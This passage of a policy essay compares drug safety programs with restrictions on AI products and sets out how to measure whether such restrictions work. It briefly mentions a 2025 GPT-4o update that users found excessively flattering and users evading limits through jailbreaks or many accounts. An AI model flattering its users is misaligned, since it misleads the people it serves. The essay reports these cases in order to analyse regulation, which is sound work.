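Carpenter and Ezell also mention that when drugs were approved in 2008, companies committed to 85 further studies, but five years later they had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments. A regulator that allows a model to be released on the promise of later evidence should expect delays unless it can penalize them.

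### The case against approval

Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a newsletter post responding to Hassett, argues that excessive caution kills people. The FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The post cites estimates that such delays cause thousands of deaths a year. Officials take the blame when a drug harms patients, but not when people die because a drug was unavailable. The post argues that requiring approval for AI would have the same effect across the whole economy, favor companies that can afford lawyers, and conflict with the constitutional protection of speech.

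The post contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months an AI model typically stays current. Most of those years go into research and trials, and the FDA's review usually takes about a year. Even a one-year review would take up most of a model's useful life, so the objection that review is too slow still holds. But the post leaves out the harm that review can prevent. Javorsky recalls that an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide for lack of evidence, while in other countries it caused severe birth defects in at least 10,000 children.

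These objections apply much less to conditions of use. A restriction imposed after release does not delay the launch, and a narrow one leaves most uses unaffected. The newsletter itself supports rapid responses to concrete threats and early access for cybersecurity defenders, a form of access tier.

Drug law does, however, connect restrictions on use to the power to refuse approval. Companies accept the strictest conditions because they otherwise could not sell the drug. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies earn most from their newest products, so they want to stay on good terms with the agency that will review the next one. An American AI regulator without the power to refuse approval would need another way to make companies comply. The EU shows that this is possible, since the European Commission can order a provider to restrict a model even though the model never needed the Commission's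 approval.

### Matching the parts

| Drug program | AI counterpart | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum dose | Time cap or rate limit | Every pill has the same contents, but an hour of chat may be about algebra or self-harm |
| Certified prescriber | Verified user | A prescriber decides for someone else, a verified user for herself |
| Required test, such as a blood count | Check by a safety classifier | A blood count measures the body, while a classifier judges words that the user can change |
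| Patient registry | Account log | A registry records what happened to the patient, a log only what the user and system wrote |
| Contraindication | Prohibited use | A contraindication is a medical fact, while a prohibited use often depends on intention |

Caps on AI use are most like dose limits for medicines sold without a prescription. In 1998 the United Kingdom limited packs of paracetamol, a painkiller that is dangerous in overdose, to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops, though anyone could buy another pack elsewhere. Hawton and colleagues estimated in the *BMJ* in 2013 that the limits had reduced deaths from paracetamol poisoning in England and Wales by 43%, or about 765 over 11 years. The study had no comparison country, so other changes may explain part of the fall. But the result suggests that an easily evaded limit can work when people act on impulse and evasion takes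 some effort. A session cap provides far less of this protection than a daily cap because opening a new chat takes only a second.

An approved security company that runs a restricted model for a client is a closer counterpart to the prescriber than the verified user is. Like a doctor, the company is an outsider with relevant skill that decides whether the request makes sense and has a reputation to lose.

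Hosting a model also resembles restricting a drug to certified clinics. In the United States, patients can take esketamine, a nasal spray for depression, only at such clinics, where staff watch them for at least two hours. A hosted model likewise never leaves the provider's premises. An open-weight model is more like a medicine that patients can take home and copy for others.

AI providers have an advantage over drug companies because they can check every request against their list of prohibited uses, although they may misjudge a request's purpose. A drug company can print a contraindication on the label but cannot stop doctors from ignoring it, as many did with cisapride.

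### A professional between product and user

Most people use chatbots without a doctor, pharmacist or anyone else to advise them. AI Now considers this a major difference from drugs, because professionals with a duty to patients strengthen the whole system of drug regulation.

Opioids show that requiring a professional's approval may add little protection. Licensed doctors prescribed the painkillers that began the American opioid crisis, and some ran clinics that sold prescriptions to almost anyone who paid. Even prescribers certified to use fast-acting fentanyl gave it to patients who could not safely take it. Clozapine's program required a blood count in addition to a certified prescriber.

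The lack of a professional is a gap for consumer chatbots, but certifying someone would not fill it unless another person or system checked the facts. The gap is smaller inside companies because an employer can decide which staff may use a model and for what.

### A product that keeps changing

AI Now calls a drug "a fixed object", whereas Just Security points out that a model's behavior depends on later training, how people use it and the systems it connects to. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes this instability as a moving target for testing before release. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) says it also makes the effects of AI harder to evaluate, but that researchers can measure those effects without understanding the mechanism, as they often do with drugs.

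Medicines also change after they are licensed, though, and *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) explains that the EU and the UK sort these changes by risk. A company can make a small change to its manufacturing and notify the authorities, but it needs approval before making a change that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness. The FDA also lets makers of AI medical devices describe planned updates in advance, so they don't need a new review for each one.

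The same sorting of changes would suit restrictions on AI. A provider that gave a chatbot a longer memory or let it use a web browser would have to check whether existing limits still worked, while a change to the tone of its replies would normally need only a note. This sorting would sometimes be wrong. The 2025 GPT-4o update that users found excessively flattering was a change of tone, so it would normally have needed only a note. Behavior can also shift when the provider changes nothing, for example when users discover a new jailbreak. *Beyond Training* takes drug surveillance as a model for monitoring AI for a related reason, which is that such monitoring follows the system as people actually use it rather than as it was approved.

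### Users who try to defeat the program

Some AI users want what the safeguards are meant to prevent, whereas most patients want their treatment to be safe. Patients' false answers about contraception in the isotretinoin program are only a weak parallel.

Controlled drugs are a much better comparison. McDonald and Carlson estimated in *PLoS One* in 2013 that 0.7% of Americans who bought prescription opioids in 2008 were probably "doctor shoppers", who collected prescriptions from several doctors at once. These buyers averaged 32 prescriptions from 10 prescribers and obtained about 4% of the opioids dispensed, by weight.

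Buyers have also defeated limits tied to identity. Since 2006, Americans have had to show identification and sign a log to buy pseudoephedrine, a decongestant used to make methamphetamine. The law also caps how much each person may buy in a day and a month. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2013 that discoveries of methamphetamine laboratories fell after such restrictions and later rose again, partly because organizers sent groups of people to buy the permitted amounts. AI resellers similarly use many accounts to get around the limits on each one.

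People can evade limits on AI use at a larger scale than limits on drugs. A doctor shopper has to visit several offices, and a pseudoephedrine ring needs a real person for each purchase, but an AI reseller can run thousands of accounts at once. Identity checks make it somewhat harder to open that many accounts.

Medicine also has a partial remedy that AI lacks. American states keep databases of the controlled drugs dispensed by all pharmacies, so a doctor can see what other doctors have prescribed. Buchmueller and Carey found in 2018 that these databases reduced signs of opioid misuse among Medicare patients only when the law required doctors to consult them. A user banned by one AI company can usually open an account with another that doesn't know about the ban. A shared list of banned accounts could close this gap for serious offenses, but a shared record of everyone's conversations would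 invade privacy far more than a list of prescriptions does.

### Harm to other people

A patient who accepts a drug's risks usually gets its benefits, but the women whose photographs Grok altered never agreed to the alterations and got nothing from them. AI Now describes a related problem with software that employers, banks and the police use on people who may not know about it and often can't refuse.

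Drugs can also harm people other than the patient. Isotretinoin's safety program exists to protect fetuses, and overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that infect other patients. In the US government's 2019 drug-use survey, about half of those who had misused prescription painkillers had most recently got them from a friend or relative. In 2017 the National Academies of Sciences advised the FDA to count these wider effects when it weighs an opioid's benefits against its risks.

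Medicine offers a precedent for counting harm to people other than the user, but some of its tools do not transfer to AI. Leaflets, counseling and signed agreement forms work, if at all, by informing the person who takes the risk, so a warning to someone who makes fake nude images does not protect the person depicted. Carpenter and Ezell also expect some AI risks to spread across borders much as infections do, which makes a restriction in one country less useful than it would be for most drugs.

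### Substitutes a click away

A patient who can't get one prescription drug needs a doctor's help to get another, while a chatbot user can switch to another chatbot in a minute. This difference is less clear for people who are dependent on a drug.

In August 2010, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin replaced it with a version that was harder to crush and inject. Misuse of OxyContin fell, but Evans, Lieber and Power found in a 2019 study that heroin deaths began to climb the month after the change, and rose faster in places where heroin and opioids had been easier to get. They estimated that each opioid death the new version prevented was replaced by a heroin death, so the change saved no lives overall.

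The people who switched in this case were dependent users, who had a strong reason to find a replacement, and the replacement was worse. The heaviest users of companion chatbots may be in a similar position, whereas many people who made sexualized images with Grok seem to have done so because the feature was readily available. Before restricting an AI product, a provider or regulator should ask what its most determined users would turn to. In the case of Fable 5, a quick comparison with other models would have been informative, because they could already reproduce the results that alarmed the government.

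### Features worth copying

The evidence that drug safety programs work is poor, but four of their rules would improve restrictions on AI whether or not a regulator approves models before sale.

A REMS must have a stated goal. Many of the FDA's goals concern what patients know, which is a weak target, so a company restricting an AI system should state which harm the restriction is meant to reduce. Microsoft named no such harm when it capped Bing's conversations, and nobody could say afterwards whether the cap had succeeded.

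Drug law also requires periodic assessment, but the intervals are too long for AI. The first assessment of an AI restriction should come within weeks, with another whenever the provider makes a major change to the model. The plan for what each assessment must contain should be legally binding, which the FDA's plan is not.

The legal test of burden, which limits how far a drug safety program may hinder patients' access, is the feature AI policy most clearly lacks. A similar rule for AI would require anyone imposing a restriction to identify the groups with most to lose, such as independent security researchers or biologists, and explain why a narrower measure would not be enough. It would also have to take into account people who don't use the system, whose interests a test based on patients' access can overlook.

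Finally, drug programs have a way to end a restriction, although ending clozapine's took 35 years. A restriction on AI could instead expire on a set date unless the regulator or provider publishes reasons to renew it. A restriction meant to prevent a rare catastrophe should end when the danger changes, for example because safeguards pass a harder test, or when the restriction's value changes, for example because an open-weight model with the same ability is released. A year without a catastrophe is not a good reason to let the restriction lapse, because such a year was likely anyway.

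## How to measure whether a restriction works

A provider that caps conversations at 20 turns can count within hours how many conversations the cap ended. Learning whether the cap prevented any harm takes much longer, and is often impossible if the provider did not plan for it.

### Process measures and outcome measures

Process measures describe how a program is running, such as how many users it reaches and how many follow its rules. Outcome measures describe the change the program should bring about, especially the harm it prevents. For a break reminder on a companion app, a process measure is the number of users who saw the message, and an outcome measure is whether they slept better.

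FDA's *REMS Assessment* (2019), a draft guide for drug companies, sorts measures of a drug safety program into five categories. They cover whether the program's materials reach the right people, whether those people take part and comply, what they know about the risk, whether they behave safely, and whether patients are harmed less. A program can succeed in one category and fail in the next, for example if doctors understand a letter warning that patients need a test but don't order it.

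Drug companies' plans concentrate on the earlier categories. In *Adaptation for Regulatory Application*, Toyserkani, Huynh and Morrato (2020) examined the assessment plans of 18 programs with ETASU that the FDA approved from 2014 through 2018. They sorted the plans' 540 measures by the five dimensions of RE-AIM, a framework for evaluating public health programs.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example from the plans | Measures |
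|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Which patients take part | Age and gender of enrolled patients | 48 |
| Effectiveness | Effects on patients' knowledge, behavior and health | Assessments of adverse events | 49 |
| Adoption | Which doctors, pharmacies and clinics take part | Number of newly enrolled pharmacies | 61 |
| Implementation | Whether they carry out the program as planned | Date the program's website went live | 371 |
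| Maintenance | Whether the program lasts | Number of patients who discontinued | 8 |

Excluding three measures that did not fit a single dimension, 69% concerned implementation. Only about 5% of all the measures concerned health outcomes. These percentages count each planned measure equally, although one careful count of injuries is more useful than a dozen website statistics. Still, two of the 18 plans had no measure of effectiveness.

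FDA's *Background Materials for REMS Standardization* gives good reasons for the imbalance: companies usually have no data from before the program, the harms are often rare, and few patients may take the drug. An AI provider that restricts a released model is in a better position because it has records of how people used the model before the restriction.

### Estimating the harm avoided

Before choosing a study, a provider can estimate how much harm a restriction could prevent. The formula below is only an aid to thinking, although RE-AIM also multiplies its five dimensions into a single score for public health impact.

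harm avoided = B × c × (1 − v) × r × (1 − s)

The baseline harm, B, is the number of harmful events expected without the restriction. The rule covers a share c, and a share v of those covered evade it. Harm falls by the proportion r among those who comply, but a share s of the avoided harm moves elsewhere, for example to another company's chatbot.

As an invented example, take a chatbot that would contribute to 1,000 injuries a year. The rule covers 80% of them, 30% of those covered evade it, compliance halves the harm, and a quarter of the avoided harm moves to other products:

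1,000 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 210

A rule that halves the harm among people who obey it therefore prevents only about a fifth of the total harm. The next table shows the effect when the provider improves one input by ten percentage points and leaves the others unchanged.

| Change | Injuries avoided |
|---|---|
| None | 210 |
| Coverage rises from 80% to 90% | 236 |
| Displacement falls from 25% to 15% | 238 |
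| Evasion falls from 30% to 20% | 240 |
| Reduction among those who comply rises from 50% to 60% | 252 |

In this example, the reduction among those who comply matters most because it is the smallest of the four factors, so a ten-point increase raises it by the largest proportion. It is also the factor a provider is least likely to know. A provider can find evidence of coverage and some kinds of evasion in its own records, but it may not be able to tell whether the reduction is 50% or 10%. If it is 10%, the rule would prevent only 42 injuries.

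The shares in the formula are shares of harm, which can differ greatly from shares of users. If the 30% of users who evade the rule account for 60% of the harm, the rule prevents 120 injuries instead of 210. Displacement can exceed 100% when the substitute is more dangerous than the original. At 120%, the formula gives −56, meaning the restriction causes 56 more injuries than it prevents.

### Adding the burden

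Suppose the same rule interrupts 4.2 million harmless sessions a year, or 20,000 for each injury it prevents. If each interruption takes a user one minute, preventing one injury takes about 333 hours of other people's time. Many people would accept that to prevent a death, but few would accept it to prevent a harm as minor as a bad night's sleep.

The average number of interruptions per injury prevented doesn't show whether another rule would be better. A narrower rule might prevent half as many injuries while interrupting a tenth as many sessions, or 4,000 per injury prevented. The broad rule would prevent 105 more injuries but interrupt another 36,000 sessions for each one, so the choice between the rules should depend on whether that tradeoff is worthwhile.

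A count of interruptions doesn't measure the burden on users, because a lost joke counts the same as a lost hour of work. For drugs, FDA suggests interviews, complaint records and studies that time each required step. It also warns that a fall in use is ambiguous, since the people who stopped may be the ones at risk or the ones who benefited most. A fall in chatbot sessions is ambiguous for the same reason. The International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology (ISPE, 2014) found that companies had not assessed burden and access consistently, although US rules require these assessments for the strictest drug safety programs.

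### Random assignment

The most reliable way to find out what a restriction does is to impose it on randomly chosen users and compare them with the rest. Random assignment tends to even out other differences between the groups. Drug regulators do not always allow this kind of trial, as ISPE notes, but AI companies could run one whenever they introduce a cap.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, showed that a randomized trial of restricting AI use is feasible. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect. That group also saw more people in person. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being.

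The trial is the best evidence so far that restricting AI use can change users' social lives, but it is only limited evidence for time caps. Participants gave up AI entirely, and those who had used it for more hours a day did not benefit more. All participants were willing to stop for $40 a week, and most used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so they may have little in common with a teenager attached to a companion character. A cap on a single chatbot would also let users switch to another, and the trial provides little evidence about such switching because its software blocked so many products at once.

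Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. This result is less reliable because 76% of the two-week group answered the later survey, compared with only 66% of the one-day group. If the people who dropped out differed between the groups, the comparison is no longer fully random.

Researchers also have to decide what the comparison group does. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to spend three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the two groups, 183 people in total, showed no overall difference in loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. But a trial of that size could easily miss a small effect. With a single measurement per person, researchers would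 need about 1,570 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues were able to use fewer participants partly because they questioned each one several times.

Researchers should sometimes randomize whole groups instead of individuals, because a teenager who loses access to an app while her friends keep it may suffer mainly from being left out. A British trial of limits on social media avoids much of this problem by randomizing entire school year groups. ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), the trial's public registration, describes a plan to include about 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15. For six weeks, half the year groups use an app that limits social media to one hour a day and blocks it from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., while the others install the same app without limits. The researchers chose anxiety as the main outcome in advance, and the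 trial runs until May 2027.

Assigning pupils by year group reduces statistical precision, because pupils in the same year group tend to resemble each other. If only 2% of the variation in anxiety lay between year groups, 4,500 pupils in 33 groups would provide about as much information as 1,200 unrelated pupils.

Random assignment by account can give the wrong answer for restrictions on misuse. A fraudster with accounts in both groups could move his work to the unrestricted ones. The restricted accounts would then look safer even if total fraud stayed the same. The provider would have to assign all linked accounts to the same group, or restrict whole countries and measure total fraud in each.

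If a provider thinks it wrong to leave some users unprotected, it can introduce the restriction region by region, in random order, and use the regions still waiting as the comparison. This works well for effects that appear within weeks. It cannot reveal slow effects, because the comparison ends once every region has the restriction.

### Before-and-after comparisons

When random assignment is impossible, a provider can use an interrupted time series, which tracks harm over many weeks before and after a restriction. ISPE, citing earlier research, describes this design as the strongest alternative to random assignment for evaluating health policies. The long series helps to separate the restriction's effect from any existing trend.

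Evidence that a restriction works is much stronger with a comparison group. For example, a provider might cap conversations in one country and see unsafe replies there fall from 50 to 30 per 100,000 conversations. If they fall from 50 to 40 over the same months in a similar country without the cap, perhaps because the provider improved the model, then the cap's estimated effect is a reduction of about 10 per 100,000, half the total fall in the first country.

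Even this comparison fails if something else happens in the first country at the same time, such as a news story about chatbots and suicide. Bing's session cap had the same problem, because Microsoft made other changes to Bing in the same weeks.

A restriction can also change the share of harms that people report. Suppose 100 users are harmed in the month before a restriction, and 10 of them tell the provider. The restriction cuts the number harmed to 50 the next month, but it comes with a new reporting button, and 20 of the 50 report. Reports have doubled even though half as many users were harmed. The FDA calls this stimulated reporting and warns companies about it.

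Without a comparison group, researchers learn more about compliance than about harm. *Social media restriction pilots* (2026), by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes the department's month-long study, in which 309 families tried a 15-minute daily limit, a night curfew or the removal of social media apps. EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs* reports that all three groups described better sleep and mood. The study had no unrestricted group and was not designed to establish cause, so those improvements may partly reflect what families expected. The compliance findings are more useful, because a provider needs to know before a larger trial that families complied least with the 15-minute limit and found the curfew easiest.

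### Cut-offs such as age 18

A rule that starts or stops at a fixed point allows another comparison, which statisticians call a regression discontinuity. If an app closes its chat to users under 18, researchers can compare users who are a month short of 18 with users who turned 18 a month ago. The two groups are otherwise nearly alike, so a sudden difference in sleep or loneliness at exactly 18 is probably an effect of the rule.

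Errors in age checks make it harder to compare users just under 18 with those just over. If the app blocks 80% of the younger group and wrongly blocks 10% of the older group, their chances of being blocked differ by only 70 percentage points. A 7-point difference in late-night use would then imply an effect of about 10 points on the users whose access depends on the rule.

Comparing users just under and just over 18 measures a restriction's effect only near that age. It reveals little about 13-year-olds, who may be more vulnerable. Other things also change at 18, such as the rules of other apps. The comparison also fails if users supply their own birth dates, since a determined 17-year-old will claim to be 18. A provider that estimates age from behavior could instead compare users just above and below its threshold score, which they can't easily manipulate. But those users' ages are the hardest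 to estimate, so they may not be typical.

### Why rare harms need millions of users

All these designs need enough cases to tell a real fall from luck. For two groups of equal size, the number of users each group needs is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the risk without the restriction and p₂ the risk with it. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (the power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level).

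To detect that a restriction cuts a harm from 1 in 100,000 users to 1 in 200,000, researchers would need about 4.7 million users per group. They would expect only about 47 cases in the unrestricted group and 24 in the restricted group. If the restriction halved a harm that was a hundred times as common, they would need only about 47,000 users per group.

Evasion increases the number of users a study needs. If 30% of the restricted group evade the rule and keep their original risk, the group's overall risk falls by 35% instead of 50%, and the number needed rises from 4.7 million to about 10.6 million per group. Poor reporting has an even larger effect. If the provider learns of only one case in ten, the study needs 47 million users per group, even without evasion.

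The largest AI companies have enough users for some of these studies, but smaller ones do not, and no company can measure a fall in catastrophes that have never happened. If no case occurs among 10 million restricted users, the true risk could still be as high as about 3 in 10 million, at the usual 95% confidence level. For such dangers, a provider has to rely on tests and on evidence about the steps that lead to the harm.

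### Substitute measures

A provider that cannot count a rare harm can count something more common that usually comes before it. Drug researchers do this when they count drug-exposed pregnancies instead of birth defects. AI providers could count unsafe replies about suicide, successful jailbreaks in tests or hours of use after midnight.

A substitute measure is useful only if reducing it also reduces the harm. Hours of use are easy to count, but a teenager who spends less time on one chatbot may spend more on another or lie awake anyway. A company may also improve its figures without helping anyone. If staff have a target for fewer flagged conversations, the easiest way to meet it is to make the classifier that flags them less sensitive.

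A restriction can also change how accurately its effects are measured. Safety classifiers miss more in long inputs, so they may flag a larger share of unsafe replies after a cap on session length than before, even as the real number falls. To check for this, the provider could have trained reviewers label a random sample of conversations from before and after the cap, including ones the classifier passed. This reduces users' privacy somewhat, which is a reason to keep the sample small or ask for consent.

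Where possible, a company should track both the harm and the substitute measure. *Putting the Pieces Together*, a set of FDA training slides (Robottom and Sammarco, 2024), gives an invented example of a drug that damaged heart valves in 25% of trial patients. The target for the drug's safety program is that more than 99% of patients have heart scans on schedule. The company also tracks valve damage, which should be no more common than in the trial. If nearly everyone gets scanned and the damage still rises, the scans are not enough.

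### What to fix before imposing a restriction

In its 2024 draft guidance on the REMS logic model, a framework for designing and assessing drug safety programs, the FDA recommends that companies choose a key performance indicator in advance, as researchers choose the main outcome of a clinical trial. They should also set a baseline and a threshold for success. Otherwise a company can search through dozens of measures afterwards and publish the one that improved.

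An AI provider's plan could fit on a page. Take a companion app that intends to limit 16- and 17-year-olds to two hours a day:

- **Goal:** to reduce the share who sleep less than six hours on school nights from 20% to 16%.
- **Measure of harm:** a sleep survey of randomly chosen users with and without the cap. About 1,440 in each group would be enough to detect this change.
- **Measures of burden:** the number of harmless sessions the cap interrupts, what users say they lost, and how many moved to another chatbot.
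- **Review date:** eight weeks after the cap begins.

The plan should also specify which results would lead the provider to loosen, tighten or end the cap. The FDA's draft compares whether a program met its target with whether patients' health outcomes are reassuring or worrying. The table adapts that comparison to a restriction on AI.

| | Harm has fallen to the target | Harm is still above the target |
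|---|---|---|
| Most users comply | Keep the restriction and test a looser version | End or redesign it, because compliance is not preventing the harm |
| Many users evade it | Check whether something else reduced the harm, and if so end it | Tighten enforcement if the rule helps those who comply, otherwise end it |

A high burden on users can justify loosening or ending the cap even when harm has fallen to the target. The provider should therefore also set a maximum burden, such as a number of interrupted sessions for each teenager who sleeps longer.

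Many reviews will be too uncertain to fit any of these cells, so the plan needs a rule for them. If the harm is common, as poor sleep is, a larger study is affordable, and the cap should lapse unless the provider commits to one. If the harm is rare and severe, the provider can reasonably renew the restriction for a fixed period, as long as it names the evidence that would change its decision.
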